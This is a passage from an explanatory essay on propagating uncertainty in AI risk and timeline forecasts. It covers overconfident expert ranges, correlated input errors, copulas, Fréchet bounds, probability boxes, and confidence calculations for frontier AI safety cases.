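All of these results assume that the input ranges are accurate. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and university students about the IT industry and the students' university, and found the two groups about equally overconfident. They explain that the experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the true value, which raised the share that contained it, but were also narrower, which lowered that share.

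Suppose the ranges in the risk example are too narrow, so that the true probability of a step lies between 0.1 and 0.4 only half the time rather than 90% of the time. The central half of a normal distribution extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.645 for the central 90%, so the standard deviation of each logarithm must be 2.44 times as large as before. The 90% range of the product widens from a factor of 4.7 either side of the median to a factor of about 44, and now runs from 0.000007 to 0.014.

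About 6% of the draws for each step now exceed 1, and capping them at 1 lowers the upper end of that range to a little under 0.01, still about six times the original 0.0015. In the timeline example, the standard deviation rises from 6.6 to 17 months and nearly 5% of the doubling times are negative, so the forecaster would have to switch to a distribution that allows only positive values.

More runs don't help with any of this. Going from 10,000 runs to a million cuts the sampling error of the upper end from 2% to 0.2%, while the overconfidently narrow inputs move it by several hundred percent. OIML quotes the GUM's warning that the quality of an uncertainty figure depends on the "understanding, critical analysis, and integrity" of the people who produce it.

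It is hard to know how overconfident the experts behind a particular AI forecast are, and the evidence from other fields varies a good deal. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' 90% ranges contained the truth only 30% to 35% of the time. One of the strategies tested was Fermi estimation, in which people break a hard question into easier parts, but hit rates hardly differed between conditions. This is discouraging for chains of estimates, which use the same approach.

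*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that specialists did better. The 93 experts gave 75% ranges for four outcomes, so about three of the four should have fallen inside. On average, 1.82 did, compared with 0.49 for 1,459 non-experts. If the experts' errors followed a normal distribution, the standard deviations implied by their ranges should have been about 1.9 times as large. The same correction in the risk example would give a factor of about 19 instead of 44. But four outcomes of a single pandemic are a small sample, and one surprise could have put outcomes outside most of the experts' ranges at once.

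The narrow ranges people give aren't safe to use in a simulation, which assumes that a 90% range contains the true value 90% of the time. Some writers doubt that these ranges show a failure of reasoning. *the case for overconfidence is overstated* discusses the argument that people trade accuracy for informativeness, as when a dinner guest promises to come at "5:30ish" instead of between 5 and 8. That may well explain why people give narrow ranges.

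Multiplying every range by a fixed factor is a useful stress test but a poor general correction. In *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says he doesn't know this literature very well, but his impression is that no mathematical fix works consistently, while changing how the question is asked might help a lot. Haran tested one such change in a dissertation, asking participants to divide 100% among bins covering every possible value. The ranges computed from their answers contained the true value significantly more often than the 90% ranges they gave directly. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for 80% ranges, on the grounds that these typically show less overconfidence.

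Another approach is to test the experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' assessments of 580 quantities from their own fields, used to check their calibration. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved point predictions by 46% over combining the experts' medians. Weighting the experts by their test performance raised the improvement to 65%. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured interviews with calibration for AI risk models too. Test questions that resemble the real ones are hard to find, since few people have a track record on, say, the chance that an AI-assisted attacker gets past a particular defence.

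Language models used in place of the experts have the same problem. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models for ranges on order-of-magnitude questions. For both frontier and open-source models, the ranges contained the true answer less often than their stated confidence levels implied.

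## How correlated inputs change the output range

The simulated ranges for both examples assume that the inputs are independent. In the risk example, assuming independence narrowed the range from a factor of 32 on either side of the best guess to a factor of 4.7. If the inputs are correlated, some or all of that reduction disappears.

### Dependent events and correlated errors

Analysts use the word "dependence" both for events that affect each other and for estimates that are wrong together. The two need different treatment.

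An attacker who got into a network with an administrator's password will find it easier to gain wider access, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. The risk example already accounts for this dependence because each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. If we have only the unconditional probabilities, the chance of all the events happening depends heavily on how they are related. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with two events that have probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22. The chance of both is 0.064 if they are independent, 0.22 if the rarer one never happens without the other, and zero if they exclude each other.

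An expert who underrates the tools attackers now have will probably underrate them at every step, so errors in the estimates tend to be correlated. If the true chance of the second step turns out to be 0.4 instead of 0.2, the chance of the third is probably above 0.2 as well. Conditioning on earlier successes doesn't remove this correlation, because the same expert still estimates each conditional probability.

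Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the chances that individual components fail, a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They have long distinguished common-cause failures from what Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call the state-of-knowledge correlation in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A flood that disables every pump in one system is a common-cause failure. The state-of-knowledge correlation arises because engineers estimate the failure rate of all pumps of a given type from the same records. If those records understate the rate, the estimate will be too low for every such pump in the plant, including pumps that the same flood could not reach. Drouin and colleagues warn that modelling one of these effects does not account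 for the other.

### The covariance term

For correlated inputs, the average of e1 × e2 in the error formula is no longer zero. This average is the covariance of the two inputs, and it equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The correlation, written ρ, runs from −1 to 1. With two inputs, the formula becomes

variance of output ≈ c1² × sd1² + c2² × sd2² + 2 × ρ × c1 × c2 × sd1 × sd2

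where sd1 and sd2 are the standard deviations of the inputs and c1 and c2 are the slopes, as before. Longer chains have one such extra term for every pair of inputs.

Only the last term can be negative. Correlation widens the range when that term is positive and narrows it when it is negative. In a sum, or a product of positive numbers, raising either input raises the output, so a positive correlation widens the range and a negative one narrows it. These effects are reversed in a difference, or a ratio of positive numbers, because raising one input raises the output and raising the other lowers it. Suppose two inputs each contribute 3 months to the standard deviation of a forecast. If they are uncorrelated, the combined standard deviation is 4.2 months. If their correlation is 1, it is 6 months when they affect the forecast in the same direction and zero when they affect it in opposite directions.

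The current and target horizons in the timeline example affect the forecast in opposite directions. If the benchmark's developers overestimated how long people take on every task, the current horizon is too high. If the forecaster chose the target based on tasks that the same developers timed, the target is too high by the same factor and the error cancels. A correlation of 0.5 between the two horizons lowers the standard deviation of the forecast from 6.6 to 5.8 months, and a correlation of 1 lowers it to 4.9, the contribution of the doubling time alone. The error would not cancel if the target were defined as a month of someone's actual working time, because that target would not share it.

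In practice, assuming independence usually, though not always, makes the output range too narrow, because risk estimates are mostly products and cost estimates are sums. Thibault (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Correlation in Modelling Construction Cost Uncertainty*, simulated construction projects with correlated cost items and then analysed them as if the items were independent. In most cases this understated the uncertainty of the total cost.

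### The risk example with correlated probabilities

In logarithms, the product of the five probabilities becomes a sum of five terms with equal variances. The variance of the sum is the total of those five variances plus twice the covariance of each of the ten pairs of terms. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, this equals 5 + 20ρ times the variance of one term. Each probability has a 90% range that extends a factor of 2 either side of its median, so the 90% range for the product extends a factor of 2 to the power √(5 + 20ρ) either side of its median.

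| Correlation of each pair | Factor either side of median | 90% range of product | Mean of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 0.00007 to 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.00004 to 0.0026 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.00002 to 0.0047 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 32 | 0.00001 to 0.0102 | 0.0029 |

The median is 0.00032 in every row, so a forecaster who multiplies best guesses gets no hint that correlation matters.

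At a correlation of 1, the 90% range matches the range from interval propagation. All five probabilities reach the tops of their ranges together 5% of the time, compared with 1 time in 3 million for independent inputs. The chance that the true product exceeds 0.01024 rises from about 1 in 8,500 with independent inputs to about 1 in 60 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1 in 20 at a correlation of 1.

Even a weak correlation matters in a long chain, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and a correlation of 0.1 between each pair, the variance of the sum is 58 times that of one term, compared with 20 times if the inputs are independent.

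Negative correlations narrow the output range, but they can't be nearly as strong as positive ones when they apply to all five probabilities. If the second and third probabilities both tend to be low when the first is high, they tend to be low together, which makes it hard for them to be negatively correlated with each other. The formula reflects this limit, since the variance 5 + 20ρ would be negative for any correlation below −0.25.

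The mean rises nearly sixfold from the top of the table to the bottom because correlation lengthens the upper tail. Correlated errors therefore change the answer even for a reader who wants only a single number.

Following an attack step by step also shows this. With lognormal probabilities and a correlation of 0.5, the mean chance of success at the first step is 0.22. Success there is some evidence that such attacks are easier than expected, which raises the chance at the second step to 0.24. The chances at the later steps are 0.26, 0.29 and 0.31, and the product of all five is 0.0012, the mean in the table. Conditional probabilities can therefore give the correct mean if each one includes what the earlier successes reveal about the forecaster's errors. An expert who answers "about 0.22" at every step has left that out. Even the correct sequence gives only the mean, with no range around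 it.

### The timeline example

Uncertainty in the doubling time alone would give the forecast a standard deviation of 4.9 months, and uncertainty in the number of remaining doublings alone would give 4.3 months. An increase in either input makes the forecast later.

| Correlation of doubling time and number of doublings | Standard deviation (months) | 90% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.8 | 12 to 28 |
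| 0 | 6.6 | 10 to 32 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 9 to 35 |

A single measurement error can make the inputs positively correlated. Suppose a forecaster has two measurements of the longest time horizon, 2.5 hours fifteen months ago and 20 hours today. The horizon has doubled three times in 15 months, so the doubling time is 5 months. At that rate, it would take four more doublings, or 20 months, to reach 320 hours.

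Suppose today's figure is too high and the true horizon is 10 hours. Five doublings then remain instead of four. The horizon has also doubled only twice in 15 months, so the doubling time is 7.5 months and the forecast should have been 37.5 months. Correcting only the current horizon gives 25 months, and correcting only the doubling time gives 30. If today's figure is too low, the number of remaining doublings and the doubling time are both overestimated, so the forecast is too long.

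With more than two measurements, the latest one affects the fitted doubling time less, but the first and last points still have the most influence on the slope of a trend line. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor doesn't change the slope, so it doesn't create this correlation.

A negative correlation is also possible. Developers may have reached a high current horizon by using up cheap improvements that would otherwise have come later. Fewer doublings would then remain, but each would take longer. A forecaster who considers both effects has to judge which is larger, and the sign of the correlation is unclear until the sources of error are identified.

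### Two components with one failure rate

The simplest case of correlated error has two inputs that are really the same unknown number. Drouin and colleagues base their account of it on a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan about pitfalls in risk calculations. Two valves of the same type stand in parallel, and the system fails only if both fail to open. The engineers don't know the failure probability X exactly, but it is the same for both valves. The chance that both fail is then X², with a mean of

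mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

This follows from the definition of variance. An analyst who draws the two probabilities independently gets only the first term, (mean of X)², and so underestimates the chance of system failure by the variance of X.

In *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, NASA engineers Collier and Reistle (2024) calculate the chance of two events whose probability is uncertain. Each event has a lognormal probability with a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.016, so the 90% range runs from one fifth of the median to five times the median. Squaring the mean gives a 0.01 chance of both events. If both events share the same unknown probability, the correct figure is 0.01 + 0.016 = 0.026, so more than half of the risk comes from not knowing the probability. A simulation with 20,000 runs agreed with the 0.026 figure.

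Whether correlation raises or lowers the chance of harm depends on how the events combine. If either event alone were enough to cause the harm, the chance would be 0.19 with independent probabilities and 0.174 with a shared one, because a shared probability makes the two events more likely to happen together and less likely to happen separately. Treating correlated errors as independent therefore makes a row of defences look safer than it is, and slightly overstates the average chance that at least one of several attack routes works.

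Correlation also affects ratios. When Collier and Reistle divided one of these probabilities by another drawn independently from the same distribution, the mean ratio was 2.6. If both had been the same unknown number, the ratio would have been 1 in every run.

Hunt (2000) argues that this treatment is too conservative for components that merely draw their failure rates from the same distribution, and that treating them as uncorrelated is more realistic and still errs on the side of caution. The right choice depends largely on what the distribution describes. If it describes how failure rates vary between valves, the simulation should draw a separate rate for each valve. If it describes engineers' uncertainty about a rate that all the valves share, the simulation should use one draw for all of them. A distribution fitted to pooled records often reflects both, in which case the right correlation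 is between 0 and 1.

In a full model, the effect of correlation depends on how much of the risk passes through correlated inputs. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) gives rules of thumb. If two correlated inputs each have a 90% range of a factor of 3 either side of the median, the effect on the total stays below 10% as long as combinations of such inputs make up less than about 18% of the risk. For a factor of 10, the limit is about 2%, and with three correlated inputs the limits are lower. In several nuclear plant models that the institute surveyed, correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10%, but it was important for a few accident types, such as two valves rupturing at the same time.

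Those results don't apply well to the risk example. A reactor model adds up many combinations of failures, most of which contain no correlated pair. The risk example has a single path to harm with five correlated inputs, so correlation affects the entire risk estimate.

Before simulating, analysts usually discard combinations whose estimated frequency is below some cutoff. Drouin and colleagues also point out that if analysts compute that frequency as though the inputs were independent, they may discard combinations that belong in the model, and a later correction can't repair this. With a cutoff of 0.001, analysts would discard the risk example at its independent mean of 0.0005 but keep it at 0.0012.

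### Where shared errors arise in AI estimates

The inputs to an AI forecast often share a source, such as a benchmark. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimate how these factors would change with an AI model's score on a given benchmark. If the benchmark exaggerates what the model can do in a real network, several estimates will be too high at once. Murray and colleagues also note that attempts to assign probabilities to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often make the problematic assumption that the separate arguments are independent.

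The same expert may supply several inputs. An expert who thinks defenders react slowly will give high figures for every step that depends on a slow reaction. Averaging the experts' answers separately for each input hides this correlation. One remedy is to run the whole chain on one expert's answers at a time. Asking different experts about different steps helps only if they don't all rely on the same few reports.

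A single trend fit can also supply more than one input. In the timeline example, the current horizon and the doubling time come from the same set of measurements, so their errors can be correlated. Some published timeline models set such correlations explicitly. A forecaster with access to the data can instead estimate the correlation by bootstrapping the measurements and recording both inputs each time. The resulting pairs have the right correlation, at least for the errors that resampling captures.

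Estimating inputs from separate evidence weakens these correlations. For reactors, according to EPRI, the correlation shrinks as plants collect their own failure data for different kinds of pump. The equivalent for an AI risk model would be to estimate one step from penetration tests and another from incident records, instead of deriving both from the same score.

### A shared variable

The most transparent way to model correlation is to name what the inputs have in common and give it a variable of its own. In the risk example, this could be the skill of the attackers. Each step's probability then depends partly on skill and partly on things that affect only that step:

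```
repeat M times:
    skill = normal(mean 0, sd 1)
    for each of the five steps:
        own = normal(mean 0, sd 1)
        z = sqrt(rho) * skill + sqrt(1 - rho) * own
        probability = 0.2 * 2^(0.61 * z), capped at 1
    save the product of the five probabilities
```

The square roots keep the standard deviation of z at 1, so every probability has the same distribution as before, and the logarithms of any two probabilities have a correlation of ρ. Setting ρ to 0 gives the first row of the earlier table, and setting it to 1 gives the last.

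This approach also shows how much learning about the shared variable would change the estimate. At a correlation of 0.5, knowing the attackers' skill exactly would narrow the 90% range from a factor of 15 either side of the median to a factor of 3. If that skill turned out to be at its 95th percentile, the median would rise from 0.00032 to 0.0037. A forecaster may therefore decide to study attackers' skill before refining any single step.

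A chain with several shared variables needs a diagram of what influences what. A Bayesian network combines such a diagram with a probability distribution for each variable that depends on the variables influencing it. Touzet and colleagues list Bayesian networks and copulas among the tools suitable for AI risk models, and name better methods for handling dependencies as a priority for future work.

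### Asking experts about correlation

Most people have little feel for the difference between a correlation of 0.3 and one of 0.6. They can more easily say how they would change one estimate after learning the true value of another. An analyst could ask, "Suppose you learned that the true chance of the first step is 0.4, the top of your range. What would your best guess for the second step be now?"

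An expert who stays at 0.2 is treating the inputs as uncorrelated, and one who moves to 0.4 is treating them as perfectly correlated. For the lognormal inputs of the risk example, the new median is 0.2 × 2^ρ, so an answer of 0.28 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The analyst can also ask that expert for a new range, which should run from about 0.16 to 0.52. If the expert's range is very different, this simple model of the correlation probably doesn't fit the expert's beliefs.

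The question has to be about the true chance of the first step, not whether one attack got past it. A single success is weak evidence, and it raised the mean for the second step only from 0.22 to 0.24.

### Re-pairing the draws

Sometimes a forecaster has a separate distribution for each input and a rough idea of the correlations, but can't identify a shared variable that explains them. Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, devised a method for this situation. It draws each input independently and then changes which values are paired. It uses rank correlation, which compares the values' positions in sorted order, so a few extreme values can't dominate it.

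Here is a small version for the timeline example, with five draws of each input.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (months) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Doublings, as drawn | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Months until target | 13.5 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 24.5 |
| Doublings, re-paired | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Months until target | 9 | 16 | 25 | 21 | 31.5 |

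Re-pairing the values raises the inputs' rank correlation from 0 to 0.5. Each input keeps the same five values, but the forecasts now range from 9 to 31.5 months instead of 12 to 30.

To find a suitable order for many inputs at once, Iman and Conover make a table with one column per input. Each column contains the numbers from 1 to N in random order, where N is the number of runs. They multiply this table by a matrix that gives its columns the desired correlations and corrects for any correlations the random orders had by chance. Then they rearrange each input's draws so that their ranks match those of its column in the new table.

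The resulting correlations are close to their targets but not exact. For a target of 0.75, the average rank correlation over 100 trials was 0.724 with 15 runs and 0.743 with 100 runs. In an application to a radioactive waste site, with 15 inputs and 100 runs, the correlations for all 105 pairs were within 0.036 of their targets.

Because the method only rearranges values, it works with any mixture of distributions. Adding a multiple of one input to another would also make them correlated, but it would generally change the shape of their distributions. Ordinary and rank correlation differ for skewed inputs, so a forecaster should still check which one the software expects. Henke (2021), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, judges the method by how close it comes to the target correlation on both measures.

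### Copulas and the tails

All of these methods set the strength of a correlation with one number per pair of inputs. Ferson and colleagues caution that readers generally can't learn much from this number about how two inputs are related unless they also know the form of the dependence. A copula specifies that form by describing how the inputs' percentiles are related, and it leaves each input's distribution unchanged. The program with the skill variable uses a Gaussian copula, in which the percentiles are related as they would be for correlated normal variables.

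Different copulas can have the same rank correlation. In one example, all five probabilities share a single randomly drawn percentile in half of the runs and are independent in the other half. Each pair then has a rank correlation of exactly 0.5. This mixture could describe a forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that some common cause, such as a widely sold AI hacking tool, determines how hard every step is. The table compares the mixture with a Gaussian copula of the same rank correlation, using the inputs from the risk example.

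| | Gaussian copula | Half shared, half independent |
|---|---|---|
| Factor either side of median, 90% range | 15 | 15 |
| Mean of product | 0.0013 | 0.0017 |
| 99th percentile of product | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| 99.9th percentile of product | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Chance that all five exceed their 95th percentiles | 1 in 560 | 1 in 40 |

The two 90% ranges are practically identical, but the 99.9th percentiles differ by a factor of 2.6.

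The reason is that the link between inputs in a Gaussian copula weakens at the extremes. When one probability is above its 95th percentile, another given probability is also above its own 95th percentile in 25% of cases. At the 99.9th percentile, that share falls to about 6%. In the mixture, the share stays close to one half however extreme the values are, because the inputs reach the extremes together in the runs where they share a percentile. Analysts who expect extremes to coincide often use a Student t copula, which also keeps a link in the tails but doesn't divide the runs sharply into two kinds.

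Forecasters rarely have enough data to tell which copula is right. Among 100 observed pairs with a rank correlation of 0.5, about 1.3 would fall above both 95th percentiles under the Gaussian copula and about 2.6 under the mixture, a difference too small to detect. For most AI inputs, there are no observed pairs. A forecaster who reports only a 90% range usually doesn't have to choose between the copulas, but one who reports the chance of an extreme outcome has to decide whether a single cause could push every input to its limit at once, and should run the model with each copula if unsure.

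## Bounds when the correlations are unknown

Forecasters who know nothing about the correlations can calculate the lowest and highest outputs that any correlation could produce. That range is sometimes too wide to be useful and sometimes so narrow that the correlations hardly matter.

### All events, or at least one

In the 1930s, the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived limits that apply when we know the probabilities of several events but nothing about how they are related.

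| | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one happens | the largest of the probabilities | their sum, or 1 if the sum is larger |
| All happen | 1 minus the sum of the chances that each one doesn't happen, or 0 if this is negative | the smallest of the probabilities |

Whenever the most likely event happens, at least one event happens, so "at least one" is no less probable than the most likely event. Every such case is counted at least once when the individual probabilities are added up, so their sum is an upper limit for "at least one". Whenever all the events happen, the least likely one happens, so its probability is an upper limit for "all". "All" fails only if at least one event doesn't happen, and the probability of that is at most the sum of each event's probability of not happening. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit for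 "all".

These limits can't be improved without more information. A random number between 0 and 1 can represent the events if each event happens when the number lands in a stretch as long as that event's probability. If every stretch starts at 0, the chance of at least one event is the length of the longest stretch, and the chance of all of them is the length of the shortest. If the stretches don't overlap, the chance of at least one event is the sum of their lengths. If the parts of the line where each event doesn't happen don't overlap, the chance of all the events is at its lower limit.

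Here are three cases with five events each.

| Case | If independent | Under any correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five safeguards each fail with probability 0.1; all fail | 0.00001 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Five claims are each 95% likely to be true; all are true | 0.77 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Five failures each have probability 0.01; at least one happens | 0.049 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

The estimate for the safeguards depends heavily on independence. Each additional independent safeguard makes joint failure ten times less likely, but without that assumption the upper limit stays at 0.1 however many there are. For the five rare failures, the limits differ only by a factor of five, and the independent figure is close to the upper one. Wrongly assuming independence there can overstate the danger up to fivefold but understate it by only 2%. The same is true of the claims, because they are all true unless at least one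 is false. Assuming independence can only slightly overstate the probability that they are all true, giving 0.77 instead of 0.75.

Even slight dependence between the safeguards can make the figure for their joint failure far too low. Suppose a common cause, such as a stolen administrator account, has a 1% chance of disabling all five. Otherwise they fail independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall failure probability at 0.1. All five then fail with probability 0.01, a thousand times the independent figure, although the correlation between any two failures is only 0.09. Tests of individual safeguards would rarely reveal a correlation that small.

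Some partial knowledge tightens the limits with little extra work. If joint tests show that two of the safeguards fail together at most 2% of the time, all five can fail together at most 2% of the time, regardless of the other three. If the forecaster is confident that the failures are positively related or unrelated, the figure calculated by assuming independence becomes the lower limit for joint failure. That assumption alone leaves the upper limit at 0.1.

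The probabilities may be intervals. If each safeguard fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the upper limit on the probability that all of them fail is 0.2. The risk example doesn't need Fréchet's limits, because its probabilities are conditional. If 0.2 were the unconditional chance of each step, the chance of all five could be anything from 0 to 0.2.

### Sums and products of uncertain quantities

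Most forecast inputs are quantities, not events. Suppose a project has two stages, each of which takes between 0 and 1 years, with every duration equally likely. The 95th percentile of the total depends on how the two durations are related.

| Relation between the stages | 95th percentile of the total (years) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.68 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1.90 |
| Worst possible arrangement | 1.95 |

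One might expect perfect correlation to be the worst case, but it isn't. In the worst arrangement, the second stage takes exactly as long as the first whenever the first takes up to 0.95 years. When the first takes longer than that, the second takes 1.95 years minus the length of the first, so 0.96 is paired with 0.99, and 1.00 with 0.95. The second stage still has the same distribution, because this only reorders its values above 0.95. The total is now exactly 1.95 years in 5% of cases. (No total falls between 1.90 and 1.95, so strictly any value in that gap is a 95th percentile. Starting the reordering just below 0.95 removes the ambiguity.)

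Under perfect correlation, the totals in the slowest 5% of cases run from 1.90 to 2.00 years. The reordering brings all of these totals to 1.95 years, shortening the longer projects and lengthening the shorter ones.

Each stage takes at most 0.975 years with probability 0.975. By the Fréchet bounds, both do so with probability at least 1 − 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.95, however the stages are correlated. The 95th percentile of the total is therefore at most 1.95 years.

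The same reasoning works for other distributions. Andrey Kolmogorov had asked how far the distribution of a sum can vary if one knows the distribution of each part but not their relation, and G. D. Makarov answered him in the early 1980s. For the 95th percentile, his upper bound amounts to this:

highest 95th percentile of x + y = lowest value of [(100 − a)th percentile of x + (100 − b)th percentile of y], over all a and b that add up to 5

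In 1990, Williamson and Downs published numerical methods that extend such bounds to differences, products and quotients. If a computer stores each distribution as a list of percentiles, it can try every split of the 5%. For a product of positive quantities, it multiplies the two percentiles instead of adding them.

In the timeline example, the number of doublings is the logarithm of the target horizon minus the logarithm of the current one. Its 95th percentile is 5.4 if the two horizons are independent and 6 if one is always high when the other is equally low. Splitting the 5% evenly between the two horizons gives an upper bound of 6.4. Interval propagation gave a maximum of 6 from the ends of the same 90% ranges, so that maximum isn't a safe upper bound on the 95th percentile when the correlation is unknown.

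With more than two inputs, splitting the 5% among them still gives a valid limit, but not the tightest one. For the five steps of the risk example, allowing 1% for each gives 0.043, the same figure as the calculation with 98% ranges. Comparing averages gives a tighter limit. Over the 5% of cases with the highest products, the average logarithm of any one probability can't exceed its average over its own top 5%, which for a normal distribution is 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The sum of the five logarithms then averages at most 10.3 of these standard deviations above its mean. The 95th percentile is the lowest value among those cases, so it can't exceed their average.

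This puts the 95th percentile of the product at no more than 0.025, and some forms of dependence between the inputs come very close to that limit. The 95th percentile is 0.0015 if the inputs are independent and 0.010 if they are perfectly correlated. The chance that the product exceeds 0.01024, the top of its interval, is 1 in 20 under perfect correlation but can reach about 1 in 8 under other forms of dependence.

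Perfect correlation does give the product its highest possible mean, 0.0029, because large values of the factors then always occur together. An analyst who reports only the mean can therefore use perfect correlation as the worst case. This doesn't work for percentiles, which can fall outside the range given by two simulations with correlations of 0 and 1.

### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, gives a lowest and a highest value for each percentile, whereas a probability distribution gives a single value. An interval is a p-box with the same two limits at every percentile, and an ordinary distribution is a p-box whose two limits always coincide, so one calculation can use both intervals and distributions. In reports for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson and colleagues described how to build p-boxes and calculate with them.

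Suppose a forecaster accepts a normal distribution for the doubling time in the timeline example, with the usual standard deviation of 1.22 months, but knows only that the median is between 4 and 6 months. The 5th percentile then lies between 2 and 4 months and the 95th between 6 and 8. The box also puts the chance that the doubling time is below 5 months between 21% and 79%.

The target horizon is a matter of definition, so an interval is often a more honest choice for it than a probability distribution. If the target is between 160 and 640 hours and the current horizon is fixed at 20 hours, between 3 and 5 doublings remain. Combining that range with the original distribution for the doubling time, which has a median of 5 months, gives the following box.

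| Percentile of months until target | Target of 160 hours | Target of 640 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 9 | 15 |
| 50th | 15 | 25 |
| 95th | 21 | 35 |

Drawing the target at random in a simulation would merge the two columns into one distribution, and a reader with a specific target in mind couldn't separate them again. The box keeps the effect of the definition separate from uncertainty about the pace of progress.

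P-boxes can also express ignorance of the correlations. This table gives limits for the product in the risk example, with lognormal inputs.

| Percentile of product | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.000004 | 0.00007 | 0.0004 |
| 50th | 0.00006 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 |
| 95th | 0.00025 | 0.0015 | 0.025 |

The box is much wider than the 90% range for independent inputs, which extended a factor of 4.7 either side of the median. Its outer limits are a factor of 77 either side of that same value, and the median itself is uncertain by a factor of about 5 in each direction. No single arrangement produces all of these extremes at once, so the box also contains many distributions that can't occur.

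A p-box doesn't show which of the distributions inside it are more plausible. If a regulator's limit for the 95th percentile were 0.005, we couldn't tell from this box whether the system meets it. Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley, reject the approach altogether because they think probability can describe every kind of uncertainty and an analyst should make the effort to choose a distribution. That demand is fair when the analyst has some basis for choosing, but otherwise the precision of a single distribution comes from the analyst's software settings.

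### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case often rests on several claims that must all be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to work out what a developer's confidence in each claim implies for the whole of a case about cyber misuse. They used rules from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a general method for building and checking such arguments.

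Their worked example concerns the claim that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It rests on three subclaims:

- monitoring detects all new types of attack within one day
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection
- the system goes offline within one day of the safety case failing

Each subclaim has its own evidence and a side-claim, a condition the evidence depends on. One such condition is that an emergency drill resembled a real emergency. A seventh component is the claim that the three activities follow each other without delay.

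*Assurance 2.0* has two rules for combining such figures. One multiplies the confidence in each component, which is correct if they are independent. The other adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtracts the total from 1. In an illustrative example, confidence in the three subclaims is 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. The product rule then gives about 0.2 for the main claim, while the second rule gives 0 because the doubts add up to more than 1.

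Barrett and colleagues then calculated that, to reach 95% confidence overall, a developer would need 99.29% confidence in each of the seven components if one adds the doubts, or 99.27% if one multiplies the confidences. They expect such confidence to be extremely hard to justify. A full safety case also has many more components than this fragment.

The two percentages are almost equal for the same reason that independence hardly mattered for the five rare failures. At high confidence, dropping the assumption of independence barely changes the result. Reaching 95% is hard because so many claims must all hold.

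Barrett and colleagues object that the method assumes independence too easily. Monitoring, revision and shutdown may depend on the same budget, staff and research, so a weakness in one of these resources could affect all three. They list independence among the assumptions of both rules, but adding the doubts doesn't require it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that this rule gives Fréchet's lower limit on the probability that all the events happen.

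In that report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both give very low confidence in almost any large argument and largely ignore how the argument works. They recalculate the example and get the same product, 0.22 before the seventh component is included, but justify it differently. Each subclaim describes what happens once the previous activity has succeeded, so the three figures are conditional probabilities, and multiplying them gives an exact result.

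This answers the objection only if the people who supplied the figures treated them as conditional. An assessor may be given a subclaim that begins "once an attack has been detected" and still judge the revision team in isolation. As in the risk example, the assessor also has to account for what successful detection implies about the staff and budget that revision depends on. If the three figures are unconditional, we can conclude only that the joint confidence lies between 0 and 0.48.

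In other arguments, each subclaim supports the same conclusion in a different way. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automated analysis gives 90%. As with the five safeguards, the conclusion is in doubt only if both methods fail. If they fail independently, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. If they share a blind spot, the doubt could be as high as 5%, which is ten times greater.

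Bloomfield and Rushby handle this with a side-claim that the two methods are sufficiently different. If confidence in the side-claim is 90%, they multiply the 99.5% that independent methods would give by 90% and get 89.5%. This is too low, because testing alone gives 95% and adding a second method can't weaken the first. A better calculation gives 90% weight to the 99.5% figure and 10% weight to 95%, the confidence if the second method adds nothing. The result is about 99%.

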